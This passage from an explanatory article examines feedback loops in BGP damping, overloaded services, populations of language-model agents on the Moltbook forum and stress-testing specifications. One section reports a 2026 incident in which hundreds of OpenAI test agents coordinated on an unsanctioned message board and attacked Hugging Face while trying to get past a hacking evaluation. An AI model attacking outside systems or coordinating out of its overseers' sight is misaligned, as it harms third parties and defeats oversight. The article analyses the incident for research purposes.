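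Selective damping depends on information that BGP routers did not normally send to other networks. By 2006, according to Smith and Panigl, internet providers had shown no desire for routers to send it, and manufacturers had not added the capability. Routers had also become powerful enough that frequent updates were no longer a major concern. Smith and Panigl therefore advised operators not to use damping at all, writing that it had become more harmful than the problem it was meant to solve.

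*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) kept the original method but raised its threshold. It recommended a threshold of at least 6,000 for operators who want fairly aggressive damping and at least 12,000 for cautious ones. The figures come from a one-week experiment in 2010.

| Threshold | Prefixes damped | Share of all prefixes | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
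| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 261 | 0.08% | 7% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 cut the number of damped prefixes by 90 percent but kept about two-fifths of the reduction in updates. This was possible because 3 percent of prefixes produced 36 percent of the updates. Reaching the higher thresholds also takes more frequent withdrawals. One withdrawal every 15 minutes brings the penalty towards 2,000, but reaching 6,000 takes about one every four minutes, and reaching 12,000 takes about one every two minutes.

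However, the experiment did not label which damped prefixes were really unstable, so the table does not give false-alarm rates. A higher threshold cannot exclude every false alarm, because the 41 updates from one withdrawal could add up to 21,000 if they arrived close together. Anyone who can generate false changes can also use damping to cut off a victim's addresses.

Pelsser and colleagues advised manufacturers to leave the default threshold unchanged to avoid disrupting networks that relied on it. In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) found that at least 9 percent of the networks they measured still used damping, most of them with outdated defaults. Pelsser and colleagues also suggested a test mode in which a router calculates penalties without suppressing any routes, so that operators can see which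 ones a threshold would affect.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

A different test comes from research on computing services. When a service is overloaded, some requests time out, and the programs that sent them often retry, which adds to the load and causes more timeouts. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, described a class of failures in which such a loop keeps a service overloaded after the original trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) cites their view that the loop, rather than the trigger, is the root cause, but adds that control engineers and others already knew this kind of problem well.

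Charapko (2024) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 750. If a program retries each failed request once, retries can at most double the load.

| Stage | New requests per second | Requests including retries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 750 | 750 | Service keeps up |
| Brief surge | 1,200 | Up to 2,400 | Overload |
| Surge over | 750 | 1,500 | Overload continues |
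| Operator turns users away | 450 | 900 | Service recovers |
| Normal load restored | 750 | 750 | Service keeps up |

The same 750 requests per second can therefore leave the service healthy or overloaded, depending on what happened earlier. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derive the load below which the service always recovers once the trigger has gone:

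safe load = normal capacity / (w_L × w_C)

Here w_L is the largest factor by which reactions can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which they can divide the capacity. In the example, w_L is 2 and w_C is 1, so the safe load is 500 requests per second. Above that, whether the service recovers depends on how long the trigger lasts. At 750, it recovers if the surge ends before retries have raised the load by a third.

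Feedback can also reduce capacity. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests per second, and a cache (a store of recent answers) answers 90 percent of requests, so that together they can serve 3,000 per second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database. They time out before the database can return the answers needed to refill the cache, so the database stays overloaded.

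Huang and colleagues found 21 probable cases of failures sustained by feedback in public incident reports and described another at Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures. One of these was the Amazon Web Services outage of 7 December 2021, which lasted more than nine hours. A planned expansion overloaded a network, connections timed out, and retries added more load. Engineers recovered the service by redistributing and reducing the load. Because Huang and colleagues searched for this pattern, often in reports with few details, their cases do not show how common it is among all outages.

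The Twitter case began with a deliberate load test, so the engineers knew the trigger. Longer queues increased the work of clearing unused memory, which slowed the service and lengthened the queues further. The success rate stopped dropping only after engineers turned away enough requests, and it stayed below target for many minutes until the service restarted.

### What persistence can show

These failures suggest that engineers can test for runaway feedback by removing the trigger and checking whether the fault persists. They often do this unintentionally, because their first response is usually to undo the change that seemed to trigger the fault.

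A fault can outlast its trigger even without feedback, because a service takes time to clear its backlog. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests per second. If 1,200 per second arrive for a minute and nobody retries, 12,000 requests are left waiting. When the load returns to 750 per second, the spare capacity of 250 per second clears them in 48 seconds. A fault suggests a feedback loop only if it lasts well beyond that time. A second trigger can also keep the fault going after engineers have removed the first, and Huang and colleagues found more than one trigger in 45 percent of their cases.

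A quick recovery does not rule out feedback either. One cluster of database servers was running at 10 to 30 percent capacity when a large surge set off many retries. The cluster recovered on its own once the surge ended. The retries had amplified the overload, but the normal load was too low to sustain it. The test therefore detects feedback that can sustain a fault by itself but misses weaker amplification.

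Operators can look for runaway feedback loops before an outage occurs. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. Operators can then limit retries, which weakens the loop without refusing anyone's first request. Turning users away whenever traffic is high would also block a real rise in demand.

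A change that outlasts its trigger is a sign of a fault in a computer service, but not necessarily in a market. A service that fails to answer requests is clearly not working, so the failure is unwarranted if it continues after the trigger is gone. A share price that stays at a new level after a court ruling may be correct, because the ruling still affects the company's value after the news has passed. Testing whether a price change outlasts its trigger is therefore useful only when the trigger can be removed and did not change the company's value, as with a large sale of shares or a false headline.

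## Outside influence and contagion in populations of language-model agents

Agents built on language models mostly act through messages and tool calls, such as searching the web or running a program. If a thousand of them suddenly start writing about the same subject, an analyst has neither a fundamental value to compare the change with nor a price that might fall and recover.

An analyst can still fit a Hawkes process to message times, which requires only a list of events. The analyst can also rerun a simulated population without one agent, or replay an agent's inputs with the other agents' messages removed. A language model acts on the text in its prompt, so an operator who stores every prompt knows which earlier messages an agent could have reacted to, whereas an exchange does not know which prices a trader looked at.

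The main difficulty is distinguishing contagion, in which behaviour spreads from agent to agent, from a common cause that leads many agents to do the same thing independently.

### Common causes in agent populations

Many agent programs wake on a timer. Suppose 600 agents each post once an hour and never read one another's posts. If their timers are evenly spaced, 10 posts appear every minute. If every timer goes off on the hour and all the posts appear within a minute, the mean is still 10 posts per minute, but the variance of the per-minute counts is 5,900. The formula that estimates the branching ratio from the mean and variance of event counts then gives 0.96, although no agent influenced another.

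Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in late January 2026 and lets only AI agents post. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes each agent at regular intervals, called heartbeats. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) reports almost no shared four-hour rhythm in the forum's first week. Activity scored 0.03 on a scale where 0 means it is spread evenly over the cycle and 1 means it all comes at the same point. Each agent may still have kept its own schedule, waking at different times from the others.

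Shared instructions had a larger effect. At each heartbeat, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, collected over 40 days, with archived copies of the instructions. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day between 4 and 6 February. About a week later, posts rose to almost 149,000 a day while comments fell below 10,000. After 1 March, daily posts halved. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace all three shifts to changes in the instructions. The agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist.

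An instruction can also set the strength of feedback. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which all the agents followed the same checklist, normally every 20 minutes. The first step was to reply to any comments on their posts. These replies are real reactions to other agents, but that shared instruction determines how many there are.

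Agents that run on the same model can respond similarly to the same input, as the trading scenarios showed. One person may also control many agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security firm Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts operated Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write the files that determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. An owner who edits the files of 88 agents can create what looks like a new trend among agents.

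Li also found that four accounts produced 32 percent of the comments collected up to 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A fitted Hawkes model could show these accounts triggering one another, but Li attributes the pattern to one operator's scripts. Li concedes that the comments' unusually varied content counts against a single operator. Nearly all of the four accounts' comments appeared on 5 February, so the scripts may have added to the comment peak that Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to instructions.

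### Judging autonomy from the regularity of posting

Li tried to separate agents that posted on their own timers from agents that people had prompted. The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the time between posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0, while one that posts at random times at a constant average rate has a CoV of about 1. Li classified only authors with at least five posts.

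| Li's interpretation | CoV | Authors | Share of classified authors | Share of all authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Unclear | 0.5 to 1 | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | Above 1 | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts | – | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

Very regular posting is good evidence of automation, though a person could still have chosen the content. Irregular posting is much weaker evidence of a person, because automated agents can post irregularly too. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists automated causes, including replies to mentions, retries after a rate limit and a laptop that shuts down. An agent can also wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). It counts as autonomous only if p is above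 three-quarters, which puts the CoV below 0.5. If p is one-quarter, the CoV is 0.87 and it is unclear whether the agent is autonomous.

Moltbook's shutdown probably distorted the measure further. A security breach took the forum offline on 31 January, and it reopened on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the stated times are about 68 hours apart. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for four days before the shutdown and seven days after it, the single long gap would raise its CoV from 0 to about 1.1 for a 44-hour shutdown, or about 1.6 for a 68-hour one. Either value would put this perfectly regular agent in the human-influenced group. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown.

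Results from shorter periods fit this explanation. After the restart, 47.9 percent of classified authors counted as autonomous between 3 and 6 February, and 39.3 percent did between 7 and 10 February. However, a short period can also miss irregularity that would appear in a longer one.

Li found no significant association between the timing classes and signs of human involvement in the posts, such as promotional language, and the characteristics of the owners' accounts did not match the classes either. Li interprets the signals as measuring different aspects of human influence, but then neither the posts' content nor the owners' accounts can confirm the timing classification. Li also had no posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted on which to test the classification.

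The main validation therefore came from the restart. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But Moltbook had reset every agent's login, so each owner had to act before an agent could return. An early return shows that the owner was paying attention, but not that the owner wrote or prompted the posts. The shutdown would also have left a long gap in the records of agents that had posted before it, which could make their timing irregular whatever their owners did.

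Li also gives two incompatible accounts of which agents came back first after the restart. One says that human-influenced agents did. The other says that autonomous agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people re-engaged, and uses this to explain the high share of regular authors after the restart. The validation is weak because either result could be taken to support the method.

### The first authors of six viral themes

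Li traced six themes that had attracted attention outside Moltbook and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Claims of consciousness, a joke religion called Crustafarianism, and cryptocurrency promotion each began with an author who posted at irregular intervals. Anti-human manifestos began with an author whose timing was unclear. Li could not classify the accounts that first used the phrase "my human" or talked about secret languages.

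Only four first authors had a timing class. If authors of every class were equally likely to start a theme, there would be a 51 percent chance (0.847⁴) that none of the four was autonomous. The result is therefore weak evidence that people were more likely than autonomous agents to start viral themes.

Li used keyword searches to identify who first wrote about each theme, but these searches may miss a theme's real beginning. The keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

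All six themes became less common after the restart, which Li treats as further evidence that most of them depended on people. Anti-human content fell by a factor of 7.2. "My human" fell by a factor of 3.9, but Li attributes that drop to a disruption of Moltbook's suggested topics.

Even firm evidence linking a person to the posts would identify only what triggered them. If a person prompts the first manifesto and a thousand agents then imitate it, an outside shock has set off contagion. Li reports that on average 91 percent of the content on these themes was new posts rather than replies, and interprets this as broadcasting. But agents that read the feed and then wrote similar posts would produce the same pattern.

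### Replies and influence

Moltbook records which post or comment each reply answers, so an analyst can calculate a branching ratio for replies without fitting a model. In Li's data, 93.8 percent of comments answered a post directly and 6.2 percent answered another comment. Each comment therefore received about 0.06 replies on average, far below the threshold for runaway feedback. The true figure may be higher, because Li collected only 11.6 percent of all comments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues note that their collection missed some deeply nested ones.

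However, replies are only the visible links between messages. A comment could also lead an agent to write a new post, and the forum would not record that link because new posts don't include a reference to the message that inspired them. There were about 17 comments for every post, so if one comment in 17 inspired a new post, each post would lead to one more on average, and posting could sustain itself. The operator would need the agents' prompts to look for these links.

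Quick responses are not good evidence of strong feedback either, because a large population can respond quickly even if each agent rarely comments. The median time to a post's first comment was 55 seconds in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data and 34 seconds in *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026). If 1,000 agents each check the forum every 30 minutes at random times, one of them checks it about every two seconds. The median wait would then be 55 seconds if only about one visit in 44 led to a comment on the post.

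Eziz measured the likelihood and speed of replies separately. Most comments never received a direct reply, but those that did usually got one within seconds. Eziz cautions that limits on posting, agents that run in batches, and the way Moltbook ranks posts could produce the same pattern.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined whether interaction changed what agents wrote. After an early burst, the average content of each day's posts stayed almost constant, though individual posts still differed greatly. Agents adapted little to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, which the paper calls "interaction without influence".

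This finding is evidence against a general drift towards shared views, but an average over tens of thousands of posts could miss a short cascade among a few hundred agents. The paper also assumes that people take no part in the interaction, which conflicts with the evidence about owners. An agent may fail to adapt because its owner's files specify what it should write about.

### Models that assume self-excitation

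Several simulations combine language models with a Hawkes process, but most of them put the self-excitation in themselves.

In *HawkesLLM* (Deng, Ye and Xie, 2026), a Hawkes process determines when each of five agents writes a news item and which earlier items go into its prompt. Deng and colleagues fitted the process to 248 articles about the Artemis II Moon mission, with each agent representing a type of news outlet. The fitted triggering strengths therefore describe news outlets rather than language models. The model gives each type of outlet a constant background rate, so articles prompted by the same news can be wrongly attributed to triggering by earlier articles. Deng and colleagues accepted only stable fits, so the fitted model could not have shown runaway feedback.

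*POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) simulates public opinion on the Chinese social network Weibo. Its Hawkes engine combines outside events with the agents' earlier actions to decide when agents become active. A realistic burst in the simulation would support the engine as a description of Weibo, but it would not show that language-model agents would trigger one another's activity without the engine.

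The email study described earlier, *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, comes closer to a measurement because its first simulations had no Hawkes process. Agents given only a profile and past emails gradually stopped initiating conversations, and activity collapsed. When the researchers made 10 percent of the agents send real historical messages at scheduled times, activity continued, but the other agents wrote too many emails. Both results are consistent with a loop gain below one, since the agents amplified outside messages but could not sustain activity without them.

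Some of the excess came from the timer, which woke all the agents together every three hours. Letting each agent choose when to check its email reduced the problem. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful also makes them reply too readily, but they did not test this.

| Study | Where the self-excitation comes from | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | A model fitted to news articles | How closely generated text matches real articles |
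| Zhang and colleagues | An engine built into the simulation | How closely simulated opinion matches Weibo |
| *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, first simulations | The agents' own responses | Activity with and without outside messages |
| Eziz | Not assumed | How often and how quickly comments receive replies |

### The OpenAI agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Participation could have spread through the messages, or each agent could have decided to join independently because they all had the same task.

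Some facts suggest a common cause. The agents were all trying to get past a hacking evaluation. OpenAI states that one research model drove the activity, so the agents probably shared much of their training. OpenAI also found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the incident, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

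Messages also influenced the agents. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated on the message board over several days. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents ran in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Agents in separate sandboxes need some channel to coordinate, so the messages must have affected how they worked together, even if every agent would have joined the hack anyway.

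The published totals, 700 participants out of 1,200 agents, are compatible with both explanations. All 1,200 used the board, so there is no comparison group that had the same task but no messages. Evidence that participants had read more messages than the other agents would not distinguish the two explanations either, because agents already inclined to take part might have read more of the board.

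The review also covered a limited period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, while the version on Redwood Research's website gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods begin well after the behaviour first appeared in May.

OpenAI could get the missing comparison from a removal test, repeatedly running the same model on the same task in a secure copy of the environment, with and without the message board, and counting the agents that attempt an attack. If 40 percent attempted one without the board and 58 percent with it, the task and shared training would account for about 480 of the 700 participants, and communication for the other 220.

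## Writing a specification that does not flag warranted responses

With a simulator, a tester can run thousands of scenarios and use a search program to look for the ones that fail, but the program needs a definition of failure. If failure means a price fall of 10 or more, the program can succeed by supplying bad news that justifies a fall of 10.

### Searches that find the wrong failures

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a search for the most likely way a system can fail. At each step of a simulation, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by another aircraft, and receives a reward:

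during the run: log p(x | s)

at the end, if the system failed: R

at the end, if it did not fail: −d

- p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s.
- R is a fixed bonus.
- d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failure.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so once the program has found a failure, it looks for more probable routes to failure. Lee and colleagues include probability because testers can almost always make a system fail. For example, they can make an oncoming car swerve too late for any driver to avoid it.

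They used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. The search produced a near collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In some of these, one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards the other as they were about to pass, too late for any advice to help. The simulator left out the early alerts that would have warned the pilots, so real pilots would make this mistake even less often than the model predicted.

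In a market, a search whose reward includes probability can still return a warranted fall. Suppose that news about a share has a standard deviation of 4, so a ruling that justifies a fall of 10 is 2.5 standard deviations from the average. If random variation follows a normal distribution, the ruling lowers the total reward by 2.5² / 2 = 3.1. If a cascade of the same size requires five agents' random draws to each be 1.5 standard deviations from average, it lowers the reward by 5 × 1.5² / 2 = 5.6. The ruling is about 12 times as probable as the cascade, so the search returns the warranted fall.

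*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in tests of self-driving cars. The search for failures controlled two pedestrians at a crossing and the errors in the cars' sensors. All 25 failures it found involved a pedestrian moving too close to a car that had already stopped. Rewarding the search for finding varied failures reduced that number only to 15 of 25.

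Corso and colleagues therefore also tried a narrower definition of failure based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for how hard a car should brake and how much distance it should keep. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run. In a test with one pedestrian, the search now found cases such as a car that failed to stop because of sensor errors. The rules serve as a standard for the warranted response. Corso and colleagues warn that the rules' settings affect which failures the search finds.

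Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, instead reran each collision from two seconds earlier. They tried up to 100 other settings for the driving program, then a separate program trained to avoid collisions. Neither method prevented 15 of the 153 collisions in one traffic scene, or 80 of the 235 in another. A manoeuvre that neither method tried might have prevented some of these.

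The choice of standard can greatly change the results. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) used language models to design collisions in a driving simulator. They called a collision avoidable if, in the two seconds before impact, the car had either five metres of free space beside it or enough clear road to stop. By this rule, 40 percent of collisions were avoidable at a target speed of 60 miles per hour and 80 percent at 48. The lower speed cuts the rule's stopping distance from about 57 metres to 37, which could explain part of the increase. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and treat the result as weak evidence that a collision exposes a fault.

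### Two scores from three quantities

A specification for feedback needs both a standard for the right response and a rerun. It can use three quantities, counting falls as positive:

- **D** is the observed change.
- **W** is the warranted response to the outside shock.
- **C** is the change in a paired run, with the same shocks and random draws, in which the agents cannot react to one another.

The score for unwarranted change is |D − W|, and the score for the contribution of feedback is |D − C|. The specification flags a change only if both scores are large, for example above 2.

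| Case | W | D | C | Unwarranted change, \|D − W\| | Contribution of feedback, \|D − C\| | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True news | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Feedback alone | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Amplified news | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Shared false report | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |
| Correct learning from others | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | No |

The false report does cause harm, but limiting the agents' reactions would not reduce it, so the operator has to check the report itself.

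The rule needs one exception, because reactions can reduce an error without removing it. Suppose true news justifies a fall of 10, agents that cannot observe one another would lower the price by 2, and learning from one another has so far brought the fall to 6. Both scores are 4, yet the reactions are moving the price towards its value. The specification should therefore not flag a change when D lies between C and W. Otherwise, the smaller score is how far the reactions moved the price away from its value.

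The two scores stay in units of price, so an operator can set their thresholds according to how large an error matters. A ratio such as D / W gives the amplification factor, 2.5 for the amplified news, but it is undefined when W is zero, which is the case of feedback alone. It is also misleading when W is very small. If news justifies a fall of 0.01 and random trading moves the price by 0.1, the ratio is 10 although nothing important has happened.

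These scores combine the removal test with the laboratory comparison of price and value. No published study appears to have tested this combination on automated agents.

A search can use the rule as its target if the rule gives a number instead of yes or no. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a common way to score formal requirements, in which the sign shows whether the system meets the requirement and the size shows by how much. Here the number is

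margin = smaller of (|D − W| − 2) and (|D − C| − 2)

The margin is 8 for feedback alone, 4 for the amplified news and −2 for the other three cases. When the margin is negative, its absolute value can serve as the miss distance in adaptive stress testing. If the exception applies, the tester can set the margin to −2. A larger piece of true news leaves the margin at −2, so making the shock bigger does not reduce the miss distance.

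### Adding a condition on time

The two scores show that feedback made a change worse, but not that the feedback was runaway. The amplified news has a loop gain of 0.6, so its reactions die out without intervention. To identify runaway feedback, an operator needs to examine how the gap between D and C grows.

Suppose one round of reactions takes a second. With a gain of 0.6, the gap widens by less each second. With a gain of 1.2, a shock of 0.5 widens it by 0.6, 0.72 and 0.86 in the first three seconds. In words, the condition is that the gap widens for several seconds, by at least as much each second as the one before, without a new outside shock.

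Signal temporal logic (STL) can state many such conditions precisely enough for a program to check. In STL, G[a,b] means "at every moment between a and b seconds from now", and F[a,b] means "at some moment" in that period. However, STL cannot in general compare a value with an earlier one. Dluhoš, Brim and Šafránek (2012), in *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics*, solved this by adding an operator that freezes the current value for later comparison. They wanted to distinguish growing from shrinking oscillations in living cells. With their operator, the condition for a ten-minute record could be

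runaway growth = F[0,600] G[0,3] ( v ≥ 0.1 and c ≤ 0.05 and freeze[ F[1,1.5] (v ≥ v₀) ] )

- v is the amount by which |D − C| widened over the last second.
- v₀ is the frozen value of v.
- c is the size of the change in C over the last second, which shows whether outside shocks are still arriving.

The formula requires a three-second stretch in which the gap widens by at least 0.1 per second and, for each moment, is widening at least as fast 1 to 1.5 seconds later. The limit on c stops the formula from flagging a run of worsening news as runaway growth, but it also makes the formula miss a cascade that grows while news is still arriving. Correct learning can also spread at an increasing rate, so the specification should apply the formula only to changes that the two scores have flagged.

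Feedback can also make a price swing ever further to either side of its value, as in the earlier example of traders who overcorrected. If x is D − W, a condition for such growing swings is

growing oscillation = G[0,30] freeze[ F[0,10] (x ≥ x₀ + 1) and F[0,10] (x ≤ x₀ − 1) ]

At every moment in a 30-second period, the price must be about to rise at least 1 above its current level and fall at least 1 below it, both within ten seconds. At a peak, this can happen only if the next peak is higher, so swings that stay the same size or shrink do not meet the condition.

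Steady swings can be dangerous too. In one encounter simulated by Lee and colleagues, an older collision-avoidance system told two pilots to change altitude just as their aircraft were crossing. Because the pilots took several seconds to respond, their corrections brought the aircraft closer together. The aircraft crossed in altitude three times and nearly collided. Ordinary STL can describe steady swings by requiring x to keep passing fixed limits such as 1 and −1.

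These conditions use both D and C, so the checker must read two runs together. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) describes how to check formulas that refer to several recorded runs and freeze values. A tester can get the same result more simply by first subtracting one run from the other. For many pairs of runs, the logic in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) can express a limit on probability, such as runaway growth in fewer than one pair in 100.

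### Errors in W and C

In the table, the amplified news and the correct learning have the same D and C, so only W distinguishes them. Feedback alone and the shared false report have the same D and W, so only C distinguishes them. An error in estimating W or C can therefore make a harmful case look harmless, or the reverse. If the tester estimates W as 9 for the amplified news, the unwarranted change appears to be 1, and the rule misses the case. If the tester estimates W as 7 for the correct learning, the unwarranted change appears to be 3, and the rule raises a false alarm.

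A false alarm is less likely in the true news case. D and C are equal there, so even a very poor estimate of W cannot produce a flag unless the estimate of C is also wrong.

If the tester can put a limit on each error, the rule can return "cannot tell". Let w be the largest likely error in W and k the largest likely error in C:

flag if |D − W| > 2 + w and |D − C| > 2 + k

clear if |D − W| < 2 − w or |D − C| < 2 − k

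With both limits at 1, the rule still answers all five cases in the table correctly. If w is 5, it still flags the feedback-only case and clears the true news and the false report. But it returns "cannot tell" for both the amplified news and the correct learning, because the estimate of W is too poor to separate them.

### How a search exploits those errors

Errors matter more in an automated search because it looks for the highest margin, and a bad estimate can raise the margin as easily as real feedback can. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 scenarios in which agents correctly learn from one another, and the estimates of W have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. About 450 of the errors will exceed the threshold of 2, and the largest will be close to 4. A search will tend to return the scenarios with these errors first.

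Scoring each returned scenario again with a fresh estimate of W removes most of these mistakes, but it does not help if the model of value is wrong in the same way every time. For example, a model that ignores changes in the return investors require will classify every justified response to such a change as unwarranted, and the search will increasingly return scenarios with these responses. The tester needs a second model with different assumptions to detect this error.

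The search can also exploit how the tester pairs the runs. Lee and colleagues extended adaptive stress testing to find failures that occur in one system but not in another, by running two simulators with the same random seeds. Across 2,700 starting positions, their search found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that did not occur with the older system, and 39 with the older system that did not occur with ACAS X. However, once the two runs diverge, the same seed can produce different disturbances in each. In a market test, the search could choose seeds that produce a large random sale only in the run with reactions. If the sale lowers the price by 8 and there is no news, W and C are 0 and both scores are 8, even though no agent reacted. Fixing every outside disturbance in advance prevents this.

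Even with a correct target, the search may find failures that depend on gaps in the simulator, such as the missing traffic alerts in the aircraft tests. A person should replay each reported failure and check whether its steps could happen in the real system.

### Errors that cancel

The two scores can also hide harm. Suppose a false report would raise the price by 6, and a cascade of selling lowers it by 6. The price does not move, so D and W are both 0 and the rule raises no flag. When someone corrects the report, the price may drop to 6 below its value. The contribution of feedback is 6 throughout, so the tester should record both scores even without a flag.

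Errors can also cancel over time. A test that compared the E-mini's price only before and after the Flash Crash would have shown almost no change. The specification should therefore compare D, W and C at every moment and keep the highest margin. It should do this for each share separately, because if one share is 6 too low and another is 6 too high, their average is still correct.

Two feedback loops can hide each other in the same way. If one group of agents reacts by selling and another reacts equally strongly by buying, D equals C. Removing one group at a time would reveal both loops.

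### From simulation to live monitoring

In a simulation, the tester knows the asset's value and can compute both W and C, but the operator of a live system has to estimate them while the price is moving.

The errors in those two estimates may have the same cause. Suppose true news justifies a fall of 10, but it is missing from the operator's news feed, so the operator sets W to 0. If a model based on the same feed estimates C, it will also give 0, and the fall will look exactly like feedback alone. Replaying the agents' own stored inputs with the price history frozen can avoid this, because the headline will still be among the inputs of any agent that read it. But language-model agents need several replays, which take time during a fast fall.

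A live monitor also has to judge an unfinished record. The formula for runaway growth needs 4.5 seconds of data after the start of an episode, and the one for growing oscillation needs 40 seconds. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, developed a method for scoring such partial records, including those too short for a yes or no. An operator could start the replay early when the score is rising towards a flag.

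### How often a flag would be right

A search that returns 50 flagged scenarios shows that feedback can cause harm, but does not show how often it will do so. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. How useful a live alarm is depends on the probability of failure.

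Suppose an exchange checks 500 shares every minute for 390 minutes a day, or 195,000 checks, and runaway feedback is present in two of them. Suppose also that its monitor detects 90 percent of such cases and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the other checks. On an average day, the monitor would raise 1.8 correct alarms and 195 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct.

The exchange could run the monitor only after sharp price changes. Suppose there are 200 of these a day, including both runaway episodes. Sharp changes are harder to classify than quiet minutes, so assume the false-alarm rate rises to 5 percent. The monitor would raise 1.8 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones a day, so about 15 percent of its alarms would be correct. If each alarm paused trading in one share for five seconds, the false alarms would stop trading for a total of about 50 seconds a day, spread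 over 500 shares. Halting the share for the rest of the day instead would mistakenly stop trading in about ten shares a day.
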